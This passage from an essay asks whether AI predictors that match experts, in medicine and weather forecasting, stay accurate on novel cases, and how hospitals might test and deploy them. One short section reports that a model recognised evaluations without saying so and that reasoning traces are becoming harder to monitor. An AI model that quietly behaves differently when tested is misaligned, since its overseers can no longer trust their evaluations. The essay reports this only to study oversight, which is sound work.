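In 53 of the 100 mARC questions, one option is to seek more information, so a model could gain points by choosing it whenever a case looks odd. Pairs of questions would expose this cruder habit. For example, researchers could add a second version of the question about the patient on blood thinners, changed only so that he has a brain. A model that had followed the logic would now order a scan, while one that had only learned to distrust the obvious answer would still ask for his history.

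Developers could provide the most direct evidence by training two copies of a model, leaving one type of problem out of the second copy's training, and comparing the copies on that type. If the second copy did nearly as well, its skill must have carried over from other problems. Testing whether a model has an internal picture of how its subject works could add to this evidence. The Go results are a reason to follow any such experiment with an active search for failures, because the defended Go programs passed the tests their designers had in mind and lost to attackers that looked for something new.

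## What makes any predictor hold up on new cases?

Four things might help a predictor, whether a person or a program, stay accurate when the cases change: a correct theory of what causes the outcome, broad training data, simplicity, and seeing the world as people do. Researchers have tested each, and some of the best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where they can leave one type of storm out of a program's training data and then see how well it forecasts that type.

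### A correct theory of causes

Meehl remarked that no actuarial table would have predicted the atomic bomb. Nobody had exploded one before July 1945, so there were no past cases to count. Physicists predicted the explosion from a theory of how atomic nuclei split and from measurements of the materials.

In their 1989 *Science* article, Dawes, Faust and Meehl accepted that judgment based on a theory can beat predictions based on past frequencies. To do so, experts must observe the main causes, measure them accurately, and use a well-tested theory to predict the outcome from them. They thought that theories in the social sciences usually met none of these conditions. The case of the professor's broken leg meets all of them, which is why it justifies overriding the statistical prediction.

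Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that coping with enough kinds of change requires causal knowledge. They describe a situation as a network of variables linked by cause and effect. An agent (a person or a program) observes some of the variables and makes a decision. Its regret is how much worse it does on average than the best possible decision rule. A shift is an outside change to the variables, such as a treatment that cures some patients.

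Suppose the agent's regret stays below a small limit δ under every shift in a large family. Then, by the theorem, anyone who can see how the agent decides under each shift can work out an approximate causal model of the situation. For small δ, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ, and they are zero when δ is zero.

The proof looks for the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. For example, a doctor must label each patient on a ward ill or healthy, with no other information, and scores 1 for each correct label. An unknown share p of the patients are ill. An accident then infects a random share q of everyone on the ward, and the doctor knows q. The share who are ill is now

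q + (1 − q) × p

Suppose an observer wants to work out what share p of patients are ill from a doctor's diagnoses alone. The observer replaces a random share q of the patients with people known to be ill, so the share who are ill becomes q + (1 − q)p. The doctor knows this share but can't examine anyone, and scores one point for each correct diagnosis. A perfect doctor switches from calling everyone "healthy" to calling everyone "ill" when the share passes one half. The observer raises q until this happens, and if the switch comes at q = 2/7, then p must be 0.3. The observer can then give everyone in the original group a drug and repeat the test to find how many would be ill with it. The difference between the two results is the drug's effect. The estimates are less precise if the doctor is imperfect. If the doctor can average up to 0.1 points per patient less than a perfect doctor, the switch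 could come anywhere between about q = 0.21 and q = 0.36, so the observer's estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.36 down to 0.22.

The theorem assumes that the agent copes with changes to every variable that matters, including random mixtures of changes. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the outcome being predicted, so it covers diagnosing patients but not treating them. Richens and Everitt expect they could remove this second assumption. Their follow-up with two colleagues, *General agents contain world models* (2025), makes a similar argument about agents that can pursue many different goals.

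The theorem is of little use for judging any one shift. Goldberg's five-scale rule carried over to most of the seven clinics without any account of why the scales were related to psychosis. A predictor can keep working after a particular change because the change happens not to affect its cues. The theorem also doesn't cover some changes, such as a new variable or a new way of selecting patients.

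The theorem also doesn't guarantee that training will produce a causal model. Richens and Everitt point out that data on two variables generally can't show which one causes the other, however many cases there are. Someone has to intervene, observe a suitable change, or make further assumptions.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

A program can predict very well without learning the relevant theory. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most large language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits in new solar systems almost perfectly.

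The team then trained the same network to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them. The team searched for the formula that best described the network's answers and found a different one for each of five groups of solar systems. Three of the five formulas did not include the distance.

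There is more than one way to continue an orbit. The astronomer Johannes Kepler fitted an ellipse to a planet's past positions. Newton's method needs only the last two positions and the acceleration a that gravity causes:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a × (time step)²

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) showed that a transformer can learn either method. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu's team supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. Their network fitted ellipses when given a long history of positions, but developed an internal representation of the forces when given only the most recent ones.

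The ellipse and Newton's method can both predict an undisturbed orbit. If a passing star pulled the planet off course, the old ellipse would give the wrong answer, while Newton's method would still work once someone included the star's gravity. The force-based network might need further training to predict the new orbit, but the relation it has learned would still hold.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi routes through Manhattan. The best transformer nearly always chose a legal turn, but the street map the team reconstructed from its routes included physically impossible streets. The transformer also did much worse when the team repeatedly forced it to take detours.

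In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the inside of that network and found an accurate map. For 99.4% of intersections, the network's internal representation gave exactly the right set of legal turns. But the network sometimes failed to track the taxi's position, especially when the taxi had already made at least 60 moves and was still far from its destination. Such positions made up only 0.1% of training positions. In the detour test, the network made an illegal move on 25.6% of rides, but it made fewer when the researchers strengthened its internal signal for the taxi's true position.

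A driver with a perfect map can go wrong in the same way by mistaking one corner for another. The study also shows the limits of judging what a predictor knows from its errors alone, since the bad routes had suggested a bad map.

### Forecasting storms stronger than any in training

Weather is a good test of whether a program can learn a general relation from mild cases and apply it to extreme ones. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a forecasting network called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. They made five training sets and trained five copies of the network on each to allow for chance differences. They tested the copies on 20 tropical cyclones from 2018 to 2023 that reached roughly Category 5, the strongest class.

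The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. In this test, Category 5 meant a pressure below 970 hectopascals (hPa).

| Removed from training | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same |
| Category 3–5 cyclones everywhere | Far too weak, with pressure barely falling below 980 hPa |
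| Category 3–5 cyclones in the Western Pacific | Much better in that ocean than with all strong cyclones removed |
| Category 3–5 cyclones in the North Atlantic | Much better in that ocean than with all strong cyclones removed |

The versions forecast global weather about equally well, so a standard test would not have distinguished them. The version trained without strong cyclones also predicted the storms' paths about as well as the full version did. But when Hurricane Lee was about to strengthen rapidly in 2023, this version forecast that the storm would first weaken, and nothing in its output indicated a problem.

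That version's training data included pressures just as low outside the tropics, in storms that get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air. Tropical cyclones get theirs mainly from condensing water vapour, so their winds and pressures are related differently. Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped because those storms work in the same way.

Sun's team tested only one network, which is now old, and there is some evidence that other programs can go beyond their training. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), researchers withheld 96 of the longest and most intense rainstorms, including Hurricane Harvey, from a program that generates artificial storms. It still produced storms in the withheld range. But the researchers had asked it for an extreme storm, which is easier than recognising from today's weather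 that one is coming.

### Physics against AI on record-breaking weather

Physics-based weather models start from equations for how air moves, and those equations hold at record temperatures as well as ordinary ones. If a correct theory is the best protection against failure on new cases, these models should have an advantage in forecasting record-breaking weather.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) seemed to confirm this. It compared three AI models with the leading European physics-based model, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. In 2020, most of the AI models forecast temperature better on average, and all of them forecast wind better. But the physics-based model did better on local records for heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast range. The AI models' errors grew almost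 in proportion to how far a record was exceeded.

Two later studies argue that this comparison was unfair because the AI forecasts were averages. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C, and the record is 40°C. A model trained to minimise squared error will forecast 39°C, so it won't forecast a record even if it has learned the odds correctly. A single run of a physics-based model simulates one possible outcome, which can be 42°C. Zhang's team knew that selecting only days on which records fell could favour a model that often forecasts extremes, so they also compared days on which a forecast exceeded the record. The physics-based model still did better, but this test also compared averages with single outcomes.

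A fairer method compares ensembles, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 2022. Between 39% and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the European physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2, the better of two AI ensembles. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for whether a record would be broken was 24% better than that of the physics-based ensemble.

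The physics-based ensemble's main fault was that its forecasts were too similar to one another and often too cool. After the team used past errors to correct the forecasts statistically, the ensemble entirely missed only 9% to 16% of the records, about as few as the AI ensembles. Its Brier score was still worse than theirs, partly because it now predicted too many records.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI ensembles on the same year. It measured how far each new record exceeded the old one, relative to the usual variation at that place. The AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one on heat and cold records at almost every range. Their lead grew for hotter records but shrank for more extreme winds. The paper also found that rankings can depend on which reconstruction of the weather is treated as the truth, so small differences between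 models don't mean much.

These results are good evidence that AI models can forecast record-breaking weather, but they do not overturn the cyclone experiment. A temperature that breaks a record in London may be ordinary in Madrid, so a model's training data could include many similar days from elsewhere. Sun and colleagues ruled this out for strong cyclones by removing them from the training data for the whole world.

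Weather forecasts also show why Dawes, Faust and Meehl asked for more than a sound theory. Forecasters can't measure the whole atmosphere, and a computer has to approximate processes that are too small for its grid. So a forecast based on the right equations may still be worse than one from a program that learned from past weather.

### Broad training data

In April 2024, Dubai had 60 mm of rain in 12 hours, averaged over a box 100 km wide. The previous maximum for the area in the training data of the AI models GraphCast and AIFS was 33 mm, yet both models forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) investigates why.

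A model could have extrapolated from lighter rain in Dubai to heavier rain there, or it could have learned from storms elsewhere, which the team calls translocation. The training data contained many storms of the same type elsewhere with at least as much rain. The team found evidence that the models had learned from these storms, and none that they had extrapolated from weaker ones. Unlike in the cyclone experiment, the team didn't retrain the models from scratch without the other storms, so the evidence is less direct. A third AI model, FuXi, had trained on data from the same source but forecast less than 33 mm, so having suitable examples does not guarantee success.

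Broad data helps image classifiers in a similar way. In 2021, Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. They compared it with a standard network trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs.

| Test pictures | ImageNet network | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 76.2% | 76.2% |
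| Objects at odd angles or in unusual places | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches | 25.2% | 60.2% |

The two models tied on ordinary photographs, but CLIP scored 35 to 40 percentage points higher on the others. CLIP differed from the other network in several ways, including its use of captions. Alex Fang and colleagues tested these differences separately in a 2022 paper, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, and concluded that the diversity of the training images explained most of CLIP's advantage.

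But sketches were probably not new to CLIP, since the internet is full of them. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024), Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained similar models on web images with drawings and other artistic pictures removed, and much of the advantage on such pictures disappeared. Broad data seems to help largely by making fewer cases new. That is still valuable to a user, who just wants the model to get the sketch right. But it gives less assurance about a disease or a scanner that did not exist when the model was trained.

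More data also helps only if it contains the right information. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI ensemble with the European physics-based ensemble on 41 cyclones from 2025. The AI ensemble located the cyclones better in about 90% of cases, but it underestimated their strongest winds, and the physics-based ensemble came closer. Standard weather data divides the world into squares about 28 km wide, which are too large to show a cyclone's peak winds.

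Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, supplied the missing information by training a model on records of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones as well as general weather data. The cyclone records took up about 10 megabytes, and the general weather data about 20 million megabytes. The model predicted wind speed more accurately than a specialised American physics-based model did. Its average error in a storm's position five days ahead was 230 km, compared with 370 km for the European ensemble.

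Extra data can even do harm, as when a second hospital's X-rays gave the pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues a new shortcut.

### Simple rules

A simple rule has fewer parts that can stop working when conditions change. It is also less likely to fit chance patterns in past cases, which is why equal weights often predict new cases better than fitted weights do.

Google Flu Trends is the standard example of a complex predictor that failed. Its first version used 45 search terms, which Google's engineers picked from 50 million candidates because they best matched past flu levels. The engineers revised the service after it missed the swine flu pandemic, but the new version later overestimated flu for long periods.

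Konstantinos Katsikopoulos and colleagues compared Google Flu Trends with a much simpler rule in *Transparent Modeling of Influenza Incidence* (2022). The rule predicts that this week's share of doctor's visits related to flu will equal the most recent official figure. Over about eight years, the rule's average error was roughly half that of Google Flu Trends.

The rule depends only on flu levels changing slowly from week to week. In a pandemic, that holds more often than a particular link between searches and illness does. The rule always lags at turning points. If flu visits double from 2% to 4% of the total in a week, it is wrong by two percentage points. But the next official figure corrects it, so its errors don't build up.

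The comparison doesn't show that simplicity alone was responsible, because the simple rule also received a new official figure every week, while Google revised its model only a few times. An equally simple rule that always predicted the average flu level of past years would have missed the pandemic too. David Lazer and colleagues had found in *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014) that combining Google's estimates with recent official figures worked better than either alone. The searches therefore contained useful information, and the larger mistake was to ignore the official figures.

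Simple rules can also rely on the wrong cue. Predicting pneumonia only from which hospital took the X-ray worked fairly well on the X-rays that Zech and colleagues studied, but the rule would be useless at other hospitals.

### Seeing as people do

People usually recognise a cat in a photograph, a cartoon or a woodcut. Image classifiers might handle such changes in style better if their measure of similarity matched people's.

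Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations Across Abstraction Levels* (2025). They began with a task in which people look at three pictures and choose the odd one out. A person shown two dogs and a fish will usually pick the fish, whatever the colours and backgrounds. The team trained one model to imitate these choices, used it to produce judgments about many more pictures, and then adjusted several existing vision models to match those judgments.

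The adjusted models agreed with people more often. They also learned new categories better from a few examples and were more accurate on several tests in which the pictures differed from those in training. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the team compared the same models before and after the change. However, people's choices contain information about which objects belong together. The models may have improved because they gained that information, and another source of it might have worked equally well.

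Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths compared 491 vision models in *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2023). The models most like people did better on altered pictures. When the task was to learn from a few examples, both the most and the least human-like models did better than those in between. They concluded that resembling people is often sufficient for good performance but not necessary.

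These studies used pictures of everyday things, which people are very good at recognising, but medical images are a harder case. The software upgrade that quadrupled one mammography program's recalls would not have affected a program that ignored everything invisible to people. But such a program would also have missed any signs of cancer that people can't see, and finding those is one reason to use a program. A program that copied doctors closely could also share their weaknesses, such as lower accuracy on dark skin.

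A predictor holds up on new cases if the relations it uses still hold after the change and it can still apply them correctly, so using a different process from human experts is not a fault in itself. Goldberg's rule used personality tests in a way that no psychologist would have, and it still beat the average judge. The chess experts missed the shorter win even though their process was entirely human. A radiologist who treated the hospital as a sign of pneumonia would have made the same mistake as the network.

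## How should a system that matches experts be tested before use?

A hospital considering a program as accurate as its doctors can try to find out beforehand whether the program would still match them if the cases changed. The overall score on a large test is a poor guide. In an invented example, a test has 2,000 cases, 20 of them novel. An expert and a program each get 90% of the ordinary cases right, and their errors on those cases are independent. The expert also gets 90% of the novel cases right, but the program gets all of them wrong. Overall, the expert scores 90% and the program scores 89.1%.

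| Cases | Number | Expert right | Program right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,980 | 1,782 | 1,782 |
| Novel | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| All | 2,000 | 1,800 (90.0%) | 1,782 (89.1%) |

The overall gap is 0.9 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the gap would vary by chance between tests of this size, is about one point. Two equally accurate readers would differ by at least 0.9 points in about a third of such tests, so the hospital would probably report a tie.

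If the hospital scores the 20 novel cases separately, it will see the fault at once, because even a program that guessed between two answers would get all 20 wrong only about once in a million tests. The hospital would need about 18,000 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the same fault from the overall scores. The fault would do most harm if novel cases became common. If 10% of cases were novel, the program would be right 81% of the time, while the expert would still be right 90% of the time.

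A perfect result on a small group is much weaker evidence than a terrible one. Suppose the program had got all 20 novel cases right. Statisticians use a "rule of three" here: after n cases without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The rule comes from asking how high a failure rate p could be and still leave a 5% chance of seeing no failures:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

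For 20 cases, the limit is about 15%. Lowering it to 1% would require 300 novel cases without a failure. If one case in 100 is novel, the hospital would have to search about 30,000 records to find that many. The cases must also be a fair sample of their kind. If all 300 came from one scanner, the 1% limit would not apply to other scanners.

### A sequence of tests

Testers therefore have to seek out unusual cases or create them. The table lists seven tests, roughly in order of how much work they take beyond using a hospital's existing records.

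| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Use cases from another place or time (external validation) | Whether accuracy drops there | Why it drops, or what would happen somewhere else |
| Score rare groups separately | Faults that the average hides | Faults in groups that nobody has defined or collected |
| Edit one cue and keep the right answer the same | Whether the system depends on that cue | Whether it depends on cues that nobody edited |
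| Add a rare fact that changes the right answer | Whether the system uses that fact | How it would treat other rare facts |
| Give experts the same changed cases | Whether the system loses more accuracy than they do | How either would cope with a different change |
| Measure error consistency | Whether the system and experts make errors on the same cases | Which new cases will separate them |
| Compare confidence with accuracy in each group | Whether the system's errors come with a warning | Whether its confidence would fall on untested kinds of case |

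### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model, which Michigan's hospital switched off in 2020. Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an area of only 0.63.

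The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it set off alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so doctors would have had to examine eight of them to find one case. It also added little to what the doctors already knew, since only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged (7% of those with sepsis) had not received antibiotics promptly.

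The developer and the Michigan team got such different results largely because they defined a correct prediction differently. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model can score well on such a test by detecting that a doctor already suspects sepsis, and Epic's model used antibiotics as an input. The Michigan team used a clinical definition of sepsis and ignored any alert that came after a clinician had acted.

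Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong but did not use the definition that matters to patients. He was probably right about the definition, since an alert is of little use to a doctor who has already started treatment.

One external validation would not have shown how well the Epic sepsis model worked across hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that external tests of the first version found areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with multiple illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A buyer who had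 seen only the best or only the worst of these results would have misjudged how the model performed at many other hospitals.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model that each hospital system can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The second version did better at all four, with an area under the curve of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the first.

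| Second version | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold that catches 60% of sepsis | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that one hospital cannot safely copy another's. At Michigan, a threshold of 14 catches 60% of sepsis cases, and Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer.

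The model's scores are unreliable in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the study left out patients who developed sepsis before the model could give a reliable score. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model would have caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of all sepsis cases there.

False alarms also remain common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version.

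Averages can hide a weakness in the second version too. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested it on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Its area under the curve was 0.89 overall but only 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department, who accounted for 74% of the sepsis cases.

The overall figure was higher because two-thirds of the visits were by people the emergency department sent home, almost none of whom had sepsis. Ranking a gravely ill patient above someone with a sprained ankle raises a model's score, but doctors don't need help with that. The area under the curve also depended on the definition of sepsis, and was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 on the same visits under three standard definitions.

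### Testing again at every hospital

Results like these led some researchers to give up on a model that works everywhere. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, point out that researchers often choose outside data because it is available, even if it doesn't resemble the places where the model will be used. Many models rely on how a hospital works as well as on patients' bodies. They write that if a program that predicts which patients will return to hospital did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai, one would have to ask how that was possible.

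One proposal is for each hospital to test a model on the hospital's own past records, then run it in "silent mode", in which the model makes predictions about current patients but staff don't see them. The hospital would compare these predictions with what happens to the patients, adjust the model if necessary and repeat the test at intervals.

Youssef and colleagues do not estimate how much data and time the testing would take, but the sepsis studies give some idea. Dutta and colleagues retrained the model on about 250,000 visits, then ran it silently for five and a half months. Few hospitals have that many patients. The two smallest hospitals in the study had 102 sepsis cases between them in that time. If the model caught 80% of those, its true detection rate could be from about 71% to 87%, and dividing the 102 cases into rare groups would leave too few in each to measure much.

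Silent testing is also much easier before staff start to rely on a model. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied could not run both versions silently because they needed the alerts for patient care. Visible alerts can distort repeated tests. An alert may prompt a doctor to order antibiotics and a blood culture, which the study's definition of sepsis requires, so a patient may be counted as having sepsis partly because of the alert. The sepsis rate did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, which suggests that this effect was small.

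Local adjustment also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence about the others, because each hospital then has its own version of the model. Wong and colleagues could not say how well the model would work without local training, because all four health systems had adjusted it.

Most importantly for new kinds of cases, a hospital's own records contain few examples of them. Tests at other hospitals can fill some of that gap. In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) agree that one external test is not enough, but they call for more and better validation studies, along with monitoring and updating. That seems the better conclusion. Local tests are worth adding for the reasons Youssef and colleagues give, but a hospital with no record of a rare disease could still learn from one that has treated it.

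### Changing cases on purpose

Testers can't use existing records to separate cues that always occur together, so they sometimes have to alter a case. The best edits change the record without changing anything about the patient. Finlayson and colleagues describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate when the hospital changed its data-management software, because the new program recorded the same measurements slightly differently. Testers could have found this weakness beforehand by entering the same patients' measurements in both formats.

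A test that compares predictions on the same cases before and after an edit can be small because each case serves as its own comparison. If 15 of 100 predictions change when only the format does, harder cases can't be the reason. Language models may give different answers to the same question, so testers should first repeat the unedited question to see how often that happens.

Some edits are harder to interpret. Finlayson and colleagues cite a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the time of the doctor's order was more useful to a predictive model than the test result. A tester could change the time of an order from 3 a.m. to 9 a.m. and keep the result the same. If the prediction changes, the model depends on timing. A doctor who orders a test at 3 a.m. is probably worried about the patient, so the time is evidence about the patient's condition, and relying on it may be reasonable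 until the hospital changes its laboratory schedule.

The test should pair each rare, decisive fact with a similar fact that doesn't matter. In Meehl's example, a broken leg should change the prediction that the professor will go to the movies, but a broken finger should not. A model that changes its answer in both cases is reacting to anything unusual. Many systems have a fixed list of inputs with nowhere to enter a broken leg, so testers already know that the system will miss it and a person will have to catch it.

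Experts should see the changed cases mixed in with ordinary ones, because people find more when they know what to look for. Detecting a difference between the program and the experts can take many changed cases. If the program scored 70% on them and the experts 80%, and their errors were independent, testers would need about 300 for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Testing also requires a reliable right answer for each case, which may be hard to get when the case is novel. The majority view of several experts is a poor standard when they are closely divided, as with some of the Stanford chest X-rays. Elangovan and colleagues point out that calling in another doctor to settle disagreements doesn't solve this, since a different doctor might decide differently. A biopsy or the patient's later health is a better standard where one is available.

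Error consistency measures how far two predictors share errors beyond chance. It is useful mainly as a warning that a system works differently from experts, but it can miss a serious fault. In the 2,000-case example it is zero, and it would still be zero if the program had got 90% of the novel cases right. High error consistency is only partly reassuring, as the formulas 2X + Y and X + 2Y showed.

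Confidence can mislead in the same way. Suppose the program in that example reports 90% confidence in every answer. It is right 89.1% of the time overall, so its confidence looks almost perfect, yet it is wrong on all 20 novel cases. If its confidence had dropped to 50% on those cases, a doctor would have had a reason to check them. Testers also need to check what a system's score means. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 from the sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk.

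### What does evidence about process add?

Testers can edit only the cues they think of, and evidence about how a system reaches its answers might suggest more. With a language model, the easiest evidence to get is its written reasoning. The reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but testers can check it. If a model writes that it diagnosed pneumonia because of a fever, they can remove the fever from the case and ask again. If the diagnosis and the model's confidence stay the same, the fever probably wasn't the reason, unless the other symptoms were enough for the diagnosis by themselves.

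Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

Interpretability researchers try to read a model's internal activity. Lindsey's team at Anthropic long aimed to explain networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. That has proved difficult, and the team now focuses on safety work that can produce results within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Tools that translate internal activity into text have worked better, and Anthropic uses them in its monitoring, but Lindsey's team does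 not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which uses two copies of a language model. The first turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the numbers from that description. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

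Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped find cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in use, so a good result is weaker evidence if the test is easy to recognise.

These tools can therefore suggest what to test, but they can't yet certify that a model has no shortcuts. The same is true of simpler methods that approximate a model's reasoning after the fact. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can help doctors understand a model and make better decisions with it. But an explanation that fits a model's answers to ordinary cases may not fit its answers to unusual ones.

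Some ethicists think that if a system gets good results on well-chosen cases, evidence about how it reaches them is unnecessary. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. Trusting an explanation can also do harm. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies, which remove far more tissue than the tumour, on the theory that this would stop breast cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was wrong. On this view, a hospital puts patients at risk for no good reason when it rejects a more accurate program because nobody can explain it.

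This argument is strong when the cases in use resemble the cases in the test and the hospital uses the system only for the decision it was tested on. Regulators similarly approve drugs for particular conditions. But the comparison is limited because human bodies work in much the same way from one hospital to the next, whereas an AI system that reads scans may fail when a hospital replaces its scanners.

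A well-known pneumonia study shows how good results on past records can mislead when treatment decisions change. A neural network trained on hospital records ranked pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it. This matched the records because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. Testing on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the patients in most danger. The researchers preferred a less accurate model in which they could see the weight on asthma and correct it.

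The network was right about who dies under the usual care, and defenders of testing by results can correctly say that nobody should have used it to answer a different question. But someone first has to notice that the question is different, and a doctor who knows that the network treats asthma as a sign of lower risk is much more likely to notice.

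## How should such a system be used when some cases will be new?

Even careful testers will miss some kinds of case, so a hospital also has to choose who decides when one turns up. It can let the program decide alone, have the program pass cases where its confidence is low to a doctor, let a doctor override the program, or have both judge every case separately and then compare their answers.

The choice matters most when a case is new and neither the doctor nor the program detects that it is. Suppose 100 such patients need a yes-or-no diagnosis. The program answers with its usual confidence but is right about only 20 of them. A doctor working alone would be right about 70, and the doctor's errors are independent of the program's. If the doctor sees the program's answer first, a wrong answer cuts the doctor's chance of being right from 70% to 35%, but the doctor never rejects a right answer.

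| Arrangement | What happens to the 100 novel cases | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Program decides alone | Its answers stand | 20 |
| Program defers when unsure | It is confident, so its answers stand | 20 |
| Doctor sees the program's answer and may override it | The doctor corrects 28 of its 80 errors | 48 |
| Both judge first, and a second doctor settles disagreements | They disagree about 62 cases | 57 |
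| Both judge first, and a conclusive test settles disagreements | They disagree about 62 cases | 76 |
| Doctor works alone | The program plays no part | 70 |

On new kinds of cases, the doctor would do better without the program unless the hospital has a conclusive test, such as a biopsy. On ordinary cases, the program helps. If the doctors and the program are each right 90% of the time, accuracy rises to about 97% when a doctor judges each case before seeing the program's answer and calls in a second doctor if the two answers differ. This arrangement beats one doctor working alone until new kinds of cases make up more than about a third of the total. These figures assume that errors are independent, but real errors overlap more.

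Separate judgments also give the hospital an early sign of novel cases. The doctor and the program disagree on 18% of ordinary cases and 62% of novel ones, so a run of novel cases raises the rate of disagreement, which the hospital can see before it knows any of the right answers.

### How deferral works

Deferral is a system's passing of a case to a person instead of answering it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) describes perhaps the simplest method, in which the program answers if its confidence is above a threshold and defers if it is below. *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) uses a more careful method, which works roughly like this:

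1. The hospital collects cases with known diagnoses that the program did not train on.
2. It sets a cut-off that the program's probability for the true diagnosis exceeds in, say, 90% of those cases.
3. For each new patient, the program lists every diagnosis whose probability exceeds the cut-off.
4. If the list has exactly one diagnosis, the hospital accepts it. Otherwise the case goes to a doctor, chosen for a good record on the diagnoses in question.

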